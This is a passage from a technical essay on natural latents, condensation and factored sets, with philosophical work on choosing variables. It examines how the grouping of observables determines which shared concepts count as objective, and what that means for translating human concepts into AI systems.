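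Ruthenis's solution is to find a latent for each kind of tree and then look for a latent over those latents. If T stands for the properties all trees share, F for those specific to firs and C for those specific to acacias, then the latent over the firs is (T, F), the latent over the acacias is (T, C), and the natural latent over these two is T. Someone who has seen only firs would learn (T, F) as the concept of a tree and might not recognize an acacia.

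Merging all the firs into one block and all the acacias into another also gives T, so the second level of latents amounts to a coarser partition. If each block contained trees of both kinds, the latent would be (T, F, C). The data can help sort the trees, because two firs share more than a fir and an acacia do. An observer who already treats each tree as an observable could recover the kinds by comparing the trees in pairs.

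*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* extends the idea to any list of variables. For each subset, Ruthenis collects the information that all its members share and removes whatever a larger subset already accounts for. Each remaining variable is a natural latent over the members of its subset once the other shared variables are known. For example, F is natural over the firs once T is known. Some information appears only in combinations of variables, such as whether two random bits match, so Ruthenis adds these combinations to the list as extra variables. Awkwardly, two independent bits and the record of whether they match then count as three bits of information instead of two.

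All of this assumes the variables are given. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, Ruthenis considers a glider in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off. A glider is a small pattern that drifts diagonally across the grid. It doesn't stay within any fixed set of cells, so the observables have to move with it. Physicists do something similar when they follow a particle in a stream instead of watching a fixed point.

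*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025) treats the general problem, which Ruthenis calls "dataset-assembly". It consists of deciding which variables to consider, which samples of them to use and which functions of them to compute. Learning an abstraction requires variables that follow the same structure from one sample to the next, but finding such variables requires knowing that structure. Ruthenis concludes that a system must learn both together. Clustering is circular in a similar way, but nobody has written down the two corresponding equations for dataset-assembly. Ruthenis had done little work on the problem and offered bounties for ideas.

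One commenter suggested avoiding dataset-assembly by looking for what is redundant across an agent's many hypotheses about the world, rather than across pieces of data. Ruthenis doubted this, arguing that people don't form concepts by generating and comparing many detailed hypotheses, and that doing so would produce broken concepts. The hypotheses would also serve as the blocks, so someone would still have to decide what counts as a separate hypothesis.

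### Ranking latents by how far they extend

Another approach is to accept that many partitions exist, with many latents, and look for a way to tell which latents matter. A commenter worried that the world contains endlessly many natural latents and that an agent can safely ignore most of them, such as those that describe obscure species of microbes. Wentworth answered that a latent is more likely to matter if the things it describes occupy more of space and time. By this standard, most agents have more reason to learn the common features of cats than the genome of one cat, though an agent that lives with a particular cat can adjust the ranking.

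The commenter replied that a mouse needs to avoid the cat every time, and that the features all cats share may not be the ones that matter most. Extent also works poorly in the original example, because the common features of a widespread soil bacterium cover more of the planet than those of cats. The ranking seems a sensible first guess, but it applies only to latents that somebody has already found over blocks with known locations. It cannot help choose between 12/34 and 13/24, because both partitions cover the same four pieces of paper.

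### Choosing which subsets must reveal the latent

Another commenter proposed a form of redundancy that includes the strong and weak versions as special cases. It requires each subset in a chosen collection of subsets of the observables to determine the latent. The commenter prefers collections with many subsets, each as small as possible. For the clerk's single records, (A, B) can be read from records 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. Listing these pairs is more informative than saying that any three records are enough.

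In the exact case, if no observable belongs to every subset in the collection, changing the collection can change whether a latent passes, but not which latent can pass. Whichever observable we leave out, some subset doesn't contain it and still determines the latent. The latent therefore has weak redundancy, and if it also mediates, it must be the weak natural latent, which is unique.

The commenter also suggests a setting that would supply the collection, in which several agents receive different but overlapping observations. If Alice has records 1 and 3 and Bob has records 2 and 4, both can recover (A, B). If Carol has records 1 and 2, she can recover only A, so (A, B) is no longer common to everyone. What each agent has seen determines the subsets, but the list of observables is still an assumption that affects the result. If the first two records form a single observable, the weak natural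 latent over the three observables is B, so no collection of the kind described above can make (A, B) natural.

### Condensation and the cost of answering questions

Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025), which gives each group of observables its own latent, handles the donuts without anyone having to split them. Abram Demski explains the idea in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The attendant must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the attendant fetches as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

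In the probabilistic version, the questions are the observables, the notebooks are the latents and entropy measures the amount of text. A notebook for several questions can hold what their answers have in common, and the attendant can use it to interpret more specialized notebooks. Answering a set of questions takes at least as much text as the joint entropy of the answers, however the notebooks are arranged. Eisenstat calls the condensation perfect if the amount equals this minimum for every set of questions. The table compares three ways of storing the facts about the donuts, where each question is about the proportions in one box.

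| Boxes the visitor asks about | Minimum, in bits | One notebook for everything | One notebook per box | Separate notebooks for S, F and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The last arrangement is perfect. S has tags for all three boxes, F for the first two, and G for the third. The second column from the right shows why it matters that visitors can ask several questions at once. If they asked only one at a time, a notebook for each box would work just as well, and there would be no reason to store the shared facts separately.

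Eisenstat proved that if two systems of latents both come close to the minimum for the same observables, they approximately correspond. The theorem does not guarantee that a good condensation exists. For example, two fair bits and a third bit recording whether they differ have no perfect condensation. Any two of these bits are independent, so a perfect condensation cannot have a latent shared by two of them. Each bit would need its own one-bit latent, for a total of 3 bits, but the joint entropy is only 2 bits.

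*Elementary Condensation* (2026) summarizes the theory as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data. The theorem supports this for a fixed list of observables, but regrouping the observables changes the latents, as in the example of the clerk's records. Demski recognizes this dependence and prefers to think of the variables as questions that interest us, because dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (January 2026) adds that the theory, like that of natural latents, needs agents to share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

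Block size also matters in the version of condensation that uses strings of text instead of entropies. Recording a coin flip takes at least one binary digit, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. A notebook containing the coin's bias therefore saves space only if each question covers several flips. Demski calls this an unfortunate blemish and suggests letting symbols count as different lengths, so that a likely result could count as less than one digit, but has not fully worked out the idea.

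*Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes the requirement that any one observable in a group reveal the group's latent. In "almost perfect" condensation, any sufficiently large set of observables from the group must reveal it. For example, each observable might be the sum of one roll from each of two dice, out of many dice with unknown biases. A single sum gives little information about either die's bias, but a large number of sums that involve the same die can determine that die's bias. If the latents within each of two such condensations affect sufficiently different sets of observables, the latents of the two condensations match one to one.

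The number of observables does not always measure how much they reveal. If the latent is the rough shape of a coloured region and each observable is the colour of one point, a hundred scattered points reveal more than a hundred points bunched together. *Research directions in condensation* therefore lets the theorist specify which sets of observables are good enough, for instance those with a point near every part of the region. It acknowledges that the theory does not explain where this specification comes from, and that it would be better if the specification were itself nearly unique.

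Sometimes latents match only approximately. Suppose the observables are the positions of a walker who steps randomly left or right. Given the position at one moment, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it, so one can use the positions at selected moments as latents and divide the walk into shorter and shorter stretches. Two people may choose different moments. If one choice includes the positions after 100 and 110 steps, the position after 105 steps can be estimated to within about 1.6 steps, compared with about 10 from the starting point alone. Each latent in one description is then approximately a function of a few latents in the other. This kind of agreement would be useful for magnets near their critical point, where no gap cleanly separates the blocks, but nobody has yet shown that it holds there.

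### Starting without a list of variables

Scott Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets assumes less than these proposals. It begins with a finite set of possible outcomes, and every way of dividing the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. A factorization is a set of variables, called factors, such that each combination of their values picks out exactly one outcome, as a row and a column pick out one square of a chessboard. All other variables are functions of the factors. If two variables depend on entirely different factors, they are independent whenever the factors are. Garrabrant uses the independences in the data to infer facts about the factors.

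Suppose a record X is "yes" 30% of the time, and a second record Y copies X but is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the value of X. Let Z be whether X and Y differ. X and Z are independent, but Y and Z are not, because the copy is wrong 21% of the time when it is "yes" and 5% of the time when it is "no". The natural conclusion is that X and Z are the factors, and that Y depends on both and comes after X. An analyst who started with X and Y as the only variables could not have considered this.

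The later theory of factored space models, by Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, extends the approach beyond finite sets. It can represent variables at several levels of detail together, such as the pixels of an image and the positions of objects in it, which are functions of the pixels. Its central theorem is that two variables depend on disjoint sets of factors exactly when they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent.

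Factors are independent by design, so the only natural latent over them is the constant. They therefore do not supply the blocks that a natural latent needs. The data may not even determine the factors. The clerk's records have four equally likely outcomes, which we can describe by A and B, by A and whether A and B match, or by B and whether they match. The two variables are independent in all three cases. If neither coin were fair, only A and B would be independent, and the data would favour that description. But we still would not know whether to compare record 1 with record 2, or the first pair of records with the second. The theory also takes the set of outcomes as given, but an observer's set depends on which outcomes the observer can tell apart.

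Wentworth's *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* begins with the functions one might want to predict. Suppose a function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and its output for each possible input was chosen by a coin flip. If we know the whole function and all but k of the input bits, the remaining 2ᵏ possible inputs give nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones. On average, we then know only about 0.72/2ᵏ bits about the output, which is less than a thousandth of a bit when ten input bits are unknown.

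Nearly all functions of many inputs become unpredictable when a few inputs are unknown. A majority vote is an exception. If the inputs are a million fair coin flips and 50 are missing, we can still predict the majority correctly about 99.8% of the time. Since real observers always lack some information, Wentworth suggests that natural concepts correspond to functions that are insensitive to missing inputs, and that we should try to characterize these functions. The standard example is the energy of a gas, which collisions conserve.

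In the comments, one reader offered a conserved quantity that doesn't behave like energy. Each step flips a random selection of bits in a long string of fair bits, always an even number of them, so the string's parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) never changes. If each bit is a separate block, parity fails both conditions. It is completely uncertain when any one bit is missing, and once we know the parity, all the other bits determine the last one. Another reader objected that parity seemed to behave exactly as energy does.

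The two readers had different partitions in mind. If the blocks are the whole string now and the whole string much later, parity is a natural latent to a very good approximation, because it can be computed exactly from either string and the flips preserve almost no other information. If the blocks are the individual bits at one moment, they are independent, so their natural latent is a constant.

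Sensitivity depends on how we divide the input. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be when the inputs are the original bits. But we can replace the last bit with the parity of the whole string without losing information, because the parity and the other bits determine the original last bit. Parity is then one of the inputs. If 50 of the million new inputs are missing at random, we still know the parity 99.995% of the time.

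## What "objective" can mean for a natural latent

Physics, the observer and the search procedures all narrow the choice of partition, but none of them reduces it to one. Yet Wentworth describes natural latents as features of the world. *The Plan*, Wentworth's progress report for 2025, calls this approach "territory-first". On this view, the few variables that summarize a gas are the same for an alien or a superintelligence as for a human, because they follow from how gases behave and not from how minds work. Whether such a view can survive the dependence on partitions turns on which of four claims it makes:

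1. The world alone fixes the latent.
2. The world fixes the latent once somebody has chosen a partition.
3. The latent stays the same under a stated class of redescriptions, such as changes of units.
4. Different agents will in fact arrive at the latent.

*Abstractions are not Natural* summarizes the natural abstraction hypothesis as a claim about what agents arrive at. But agents can agree without the world determining what they agree on. If every clerk learned at the same school to compare records 1 and 3 with records 2 and 4, they would all arrive at (A, B), although nothing about the records singles out that grouping. The world can also determine a latent that no agent arrives at. For example, distant chunks of gas in a galaxy that nobody will ever observe can share a temperature.

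### From uniqueness to objectivity

The uniqueness theorem is one step in a longer argument. The table sets out the premises and what each one adds.

| Premise | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The data have a definite joint distribution. | Nothing about latents yet |
| Somebody divides the data into blocks. | Mediation and redundancy now have a meaning |
| Some latent satisfies both conditions over these blocks. | A natural latent exists |
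| Any two natural latents over the same blocks determine each other. | The world fixes the latent, given the partition |
| Recoding a block leaves both errors unchanged. | The latent survives one class of redescriptions |
| Other agents make the same predictions and use latents that mediate between the same blocks. | Their latents determine this one |
| Agents tend to keep only the information they need. | Different agents arrive at this latent |
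| The world singles out one partition. | The world alone fixes the latent |

In the theorem about translation, the definite distribution is whatever Alice and Bob both predict, and each latent has to make the blocks independent only according to its owner's model. The proof doesn't require their predictions to be correct. Two fortune tellers who believe that a person's fate shows equally in the left palm and the right share a natural latent over the two palms. Examining some palms would show that they are wrong, because redundancy implies that a feature of one palm matches a feature of the other. Mediation also has testable consequences, so a claim that some latent is natural over given blocks can be empirically false.

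The distribution also depends on what an observer already knows. Suppose a heating system keeps two rooms at either 18 or 21 degrees, with equal probability. For a visitor, the setting is a natural latent over thermometer readings from the two rooms. If the rooms share nothing else, the readings are independent for the caretaker who chose the setting, so the caretaker's natural latent is a constant. Both are right, because the world determines the latent only once the partition and the observer's background knowledge are specified.

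The least secure premise is that agents keep only what they need. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons for it, which they present as intuitive expectations, not theorems. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict one block from another, but can pass only a little information between them, will tend to pass on the natural latent. Second, it is the largest redundant variable, so a system that must avoid relying on any single input will tend to track it. But a system with plenty of memory could store the whole first block. *The Plan* describes natural latents as a major foothold on the problem of natural abstraction rather than a solution to it.

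Critics have mostly attacked this part of the argument. Margot argues in *Margot's Shortform* that we have no good reason to expect capable AI systems to converge on a shared, objective model of reality. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) dispute a similar proposal, inspired by similarities between artificial neural networks and brains, in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. (An *Umwelt* is the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it.) Neither objection affects the uniqueness theorem, which holds whether or not any agent uses the latent.

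### Relative is not the same as subjective

A defender can reply that relativity to a partition is harmless. Correlation is relative to variables as well. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles on a line whose positions P₁ and P₂ are independent standard normal variables. The combinations

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂

describe the same particles, but their correlation is 0.8. Nobody concludes that correlation is a matter of taste. A question about "the correlation" is incomplete until one says which variables are meant, and then it has a right answer. Entropy works the same way: a card drawn from a full pack has an entropy of 5.7 bits, and its colour has an entropy of 1 bit. Each row of the clerk's table likewise has a right answer, and anyone who gives a different one has made a mistake.

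This reply answers the charge of subjectivity, but it doesn't explain the choice of partition. Natural latents, unlike entropy, are supposed to help explain why people think in terms of dogs and temperatures. If the explanation starts from a partition, and a different partition would have led to different concepts, then much of what needed explaining is already assumed in the choice of partition.

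Being natural relative to *some* set of variables is also too weak a requirement, since a suitable rewriting of the variables made the closeness of two particles just as natural as which side of the origin they are on. Both are objectively natural in this sense, so this kind of objectivity gives no reason to form one concept rather than the other.

Velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but there is a rule for converting it from one frame to another, whereas natural latents have no such rule for converting between groupings. Someone who knows only that the natural latent over 12/34 is the constant can't tell whether the natural latent over 13/24 is (A, B), as it is for the clerk, or the constant, as it would be for four unrelated bits. To find out, they have to go back to the full distribution.

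### Choosing variables in causal explanation

Philosophers of causation have faced the same difficulty for longer. On the account James Woodward defends, one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The causes we find can then depend on how we divide a situation into variables. In one case Woodward discusses, a switch sends a train down the left-hand or right-hand track, and both lead to the station. If a single variable represents the switch, the train's arrival doesn't depend on it. Now suppose each track has its own variable and the train takes the right-hand track. If we hold the left-hand track empty, as it actually is, the arrival does depend on whether the train is on the right-hand track, so the right-hand track variable counts as a cause.

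Woodward thinks that some choices of variables are nevertheless better than others, given a broad aim such as causal explanation. Once the aim is fixed, facts rather than preferences determine which variables serve it best. For example, good variables can be set independently of one another, and the relations between them stay stable as circumstances change. Pressure is a good variable partly because the physics of gases keeps it steady enough for creatures of our size to measure and control.

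Spirtes describes an example from the history of cholesterol research. Researchers first measured total cholesterol and linked high levels to heart attacks. They later found that the total combined two kinds, LDL, which causes heart attacks, and HDL, which prevents them. Two drugs that lower the total by the same amount can therefore have opposite effects on the heart. Anyone who wants to prevent heart attacks is better off treating LDL and HDL as separate variables, whatever else they care about.

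Not everyone thinks such criteria are strong enough. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016) argues that Woodward's account, as it then stood, lacked effective constraints on variables, and so could not show that the abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best ones. This is close to the complaint about natural latents. Rice's *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (2025) instead justifies choices of variables by the limits of available measurements, data and modelling techniques, which Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". That seems a realistic account of how scientists choose, but availability differs between observers, so it does not ensure that they will choose the same variables.

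Interventions don't break the tie between Spirtes's two descriptions, because changing a single variable in either description changes both variables in the other. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both C and D. Likewise, lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 means moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

Spirtes accepts that physics may favour the positions here, since nobody could reliably change C alone without coordinating two distant particles faster than light. But this reason doesn't apply to variables that have no separate locations, such as a country's GDP and its inflation rate, or two traits of one person's character. Wentworth's argument from locality leaves out much of psychology and social science for the same reason.

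A preference for simplicity might help instead. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general and examines how far interventions and simplicity can narrow the choice of variables. The positions are simpler than C and D in that they are independent, but because they are normally distributed, P₁ + P₂ and P₁ − P₂ are also independent, as are infinitely many other pairs. Preferring independent variables would also be an odd way to choose observables for natural latents, since the variables that make a causal model simple may be exactly the ones that share no information.

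### Green and grue

Eberhardt's title refers to a puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman's word "grue" applies to green things that somebody examines before a certain future date and to blue things that nobody examines before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But the two words support different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, which would have to be blue to be grue.

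Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the two colours swapped) would need to mention the date to define "green". The two descriptions of the particles are related in the same way, since one can define either pair of variables in terms of the other.

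Mediation and redundancy do not solve Goodman's puzzle. Suppose one block is the colour of a batch of gems examined before the date, and the other is the colour of a batch examined afterwards. Alice considers green and blue equally likely for the first batch and expects the second to match it, so her natural latent is the colour. Calling the later batch "grue" or "bleen" only recodes one block, so it does not change her natural latent. Dan expects both batches to be grue or both to be bleen, so he expects their colours to differ. He also has an exact natural latent carrying 1 bit, and he and Alice agree about everything they see until the date.

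Goodman's puzzle concerns which distribution to believe, while the problem of partitions remains even when everyone agrees on the distribution. Goodman proposed relying on predicates that people have already used in many successful predictions. Applied to partitions, this would favour the groupings that have served people well. That might explain why people share concepts, but it gives no reason to expect the same concepts from an agent with a different history.

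### Patterns that survive redescription

Physicists often treat a quantity as objective if it doesn't change when they switch to other units or coordinates. A similar idea works for natural latents if we specify which changes count. A strong natural latent survives recoding within blocks. It also survives merging or dropping blocks, as long as at least two remain, but regrouping the data or mixing the blocks can replace it. Invariance therefore supports objectivity only if there is a good reason to count some changes and not others.

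*Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) suggests where such a reason might come from. A sealed box of water containing about 10²⁴ atoms can be described by the position and velocity of every atom, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. It can also be described as a continuous fluid by a few smooth functions, such as its density and temperature at each point. The fluid doesn't appear in the first description, so one can ask whether it really exists.

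Wallace starts from Daniel Dennett's proposal that a higher-level object is a pattern in lower-level ones, and that the pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Wallace finds this helpful but incomplete. A scientist who calls a useful pattern "real" and one who just uses it will do the same science, so it isn't clear what the word adds.

Wallace's solution is to separate a mathematical fact from a choice of words. The fact is that part of the atomic description, suitably expressed, approximately obeys laws of its own, the equations of fluid dynamics, whether or not anyone finds this useful. The choice of words is partly practical. We can treat either the density at each point or the mass of each region as a fluid's basic property, and the physics is the same.

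A latent's errors over a given partition are a mathematical fact of the same sort. But the comparison with mass and density holds only for recodings, not for regroupings. The masses of all the regions determine the density at every point, and vice versa, so it doesn't matter which we treat as basic. The partitions 12/34 and 13/24, however, have different natural latents, so they are not two descriptions of the same fact about what the clerk's blocks share.

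Wallace's account adds a useful test, whether a set of variables has laws of its own. Most contrived variables would probably fail it, because predicting them would require tracking everything else. But variables can pass without being confined to small patches of space like Wentworth's. Wallace notes that in the clearest derivations of fluid dynamics, the fluid corresponds to the lowest-frequency Fourier modes of the particles. These are waves of density that stretch across the whole box, so each one depends on particles in every patch.

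### When Alice and Bob group the records differently

For many purposes, it would be enough if agents with different partitions could still translate. The theorem about mediators provides a test. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of a set of records but group them differently. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's if three conditions hold:

- Two groups of records, with no record in common, each determine Alice's latent.
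- Bob's latent mediates between his blocks.
- None of Bob's blocks overlaps both groups.

To prove this, we can merge all of Bob's blocks that contain a record from the first group into one block, and all those that contain a record from the second into another. No original block goes into both. Bob's latent still mediates between the two merged blocks, because merging and dropping blocks preserve mediation. Each merged block contains a group that determines Alice's latent, so her latent is redundant over them and the theorem applies. In the approximate case, Bob's latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where m is Bob's mediation error and r is the most uncertainty that either group leaves about Alice's latent.

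In the clerk's example, suppose Alice groups the records as 1/234 and Bob groups them as 2/134. Alice's natural latent is A, which she can read from either record 1 or record 2 alone. Bob puts records 1 and 2 in separate blocks, so any latent that mediates between his blocks must determine A. The groups in the test need not be whole blocks of Alice's partition. This matters here because her larger block shares records 3 and 4 with Bob's. The earlier rule about merging cannot show that this translation works, because it requires a natural latent over a partition finer than both. The coarsest such partition is 1/2/34, which has no strong natural latent, so no finer one has one either.

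Now suppose Alice uses 13/24, with the latent (A, B), and Bob uses 12/34. Any group that determines (A, B) must include a copy of each bit, so it overlaps both of Bob's blocks, and the test fails. Bob's blocks are independent, so he can use a constant as his latent, which leaves both bits of Alice's latent unknown. Translation can also fail when both latents are informative. If Alice uses 1/234 and Bob uses 3/124, their natural latents are A and B, which are independent. In all these cases, Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible set of records.

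The test is sufficient but not necessary. For exact latents, every mediator that Bob might use determines Alice's latent if and only if she could still recover it with any one of his blocks missing. This condition is weak redundancy over Bob's partition, and an earlier section showed why any mediator determines such a latent. The converse holds because all but one of Bob's blocks form a mediator. Once he knows those blocks, only one is still uncertain, so no dependence between blocks remains. By this standard, A is certain to translate into 10 of the 15 partitions of the clerk's records, and (A, B) into 7.

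Bob's latent can be guaranteed to identify Alice's almost perfectly even if his own blocks have no strong natural latent. Suppose somebody flips either the 30% coin or the 70% coin 1,000 times, Alice's latent is which coin it was, and Bob divides the flips into 200 blocks of five. One block is too small to identify the coin, but a hundred blocks together leave almost no uncertainty about it, and so do the other hundred. Any exact mediator over his 200 blocks must therefore identify the coin almost perfectly. This guarantee fails if he instead puts 999 flips in one block and one flip in the other, because he can then use the single flip as his latent.

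Alice and Bob don't need the same partition, but the test as stated applies only if they have the same records. If Bob's variables mix the records, two separate sets of his variables must each determine Alice's latent. For example, if Alice's latent is which side of the origin two particles are on, the particles' centre and separation fail this test. Bob's variables pass if they also include the position of a third particle that is always on the same side as the other two.

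### Nearly the same predictions

Real agents never agree on every probability, and Wentworth and Lorell do not state how much difference in prediction their theorems can tolerate. Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems are not always robust to such differences.

Suppose Alice is certain that two random 1,000-bit strings are identical, so her natural latent is the string. Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that the strings are unrelated. If Alice is right, encoding the strings with Bob's probabilities takes only 0.0145 extra bits on average. Bob's latent records whether the strings are related and, if they are, what the string is. In his model, this latent mediates exactly between the strings, but it leaves an average of 10 bits of uncertainty about the first string. With million-bit strings, that uncertainty rises to 10,000 bits, while the extra encoding length remains 0.0145 bits.

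Latents with few possible values are safer. Suppose Alice's latent has two values and is exactly redundant in her model, and her probability for any event is within one percentage point of Bob's. Then in Bob's model, the values read from the two blocks disagree at most 1% of the time. An argument like the one for the mediator theorem shows that any exact mediator he uses leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the value read from the first block.

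But "any event" includes events that involve whole blocks, and small differences add up. Suppose Alice thinks the coins in the bag land heads 30% and 70% of the time, while Bob thinks 29% and 71%. Over 2,000 flips, Alice gives about a 30% chance that the more common result comes up more than 1,410 times, and Bob gives about a 68% chance. Large blocks make a latent easier to read but also make close agreement harder. Translation would still work here because both agents can easily tell which coin it was, but the bound on differences in prediction doesn't guarantee it.

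Wentworth says that a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs, instead of probabilities, handles approximate agreement better. In its main example, a customer and a bartender need to agree on what counts as the same kind of drink. This example also assumes a shared partition, because both already divide the scene into the same individual drinks.

### People and AI systems

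*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that translation matters for AI because people value things like friends and good-looking trees, not arrangements of quantum fields. An AI system meant to pursue those values needs something inside it that corresponds to those concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says that if natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into the concepts of a powerful AI system. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is right to doubt this.

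A medical version of the clerk's example shows how the partition matters. Suppose each of 1,000 unrelated patients has a 50% chance of having an infection, which a doctor can recognize from either the symptoms or a blood test. If one AI system treats all the symptoms as one observable and all the blood tests as another, any latent that mediates between them must determine which patients are infected, which takes 1,000 bits. If a second system treats each patient's file as one observable, the files are independent, so the constant latent is enough. The two systems could still make identical predictions about the complete set of files.

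The second system may still contain information about infections. If it can predict a patient's blood test from the symptoms as well as the doctor can, then something inside it must carry the relevant information from one to the other. An investigator can choose the symptoms and the blood test as blocks and look for internal variables that mediate between them, without having to find a partition that comes from the system itself. The partition is then chosen by an investigator who already has the human concept and knows where to look for it.

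Even when the theorem applies, a system may have no separate representation of the infection. A complete copy of the symptoms also mediates between the symptoms and the blood test, and a system that stored such a copy would satisfy the theorem because the infection is a function of the symptoms. That function could be very hard to compute. The guarantee is also limited to concepts that people could read from at least two separate parts of the data. Someone's unspoken feelings may matter a great deal to their friends without being recoverable from any two sensors.

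Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. They add that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. In the clerk's records, "what the two blocks have in common" could mean A, B, both or nothing, depending on the blocks, so a listener has to know the blocks to know what the phrase refers to.
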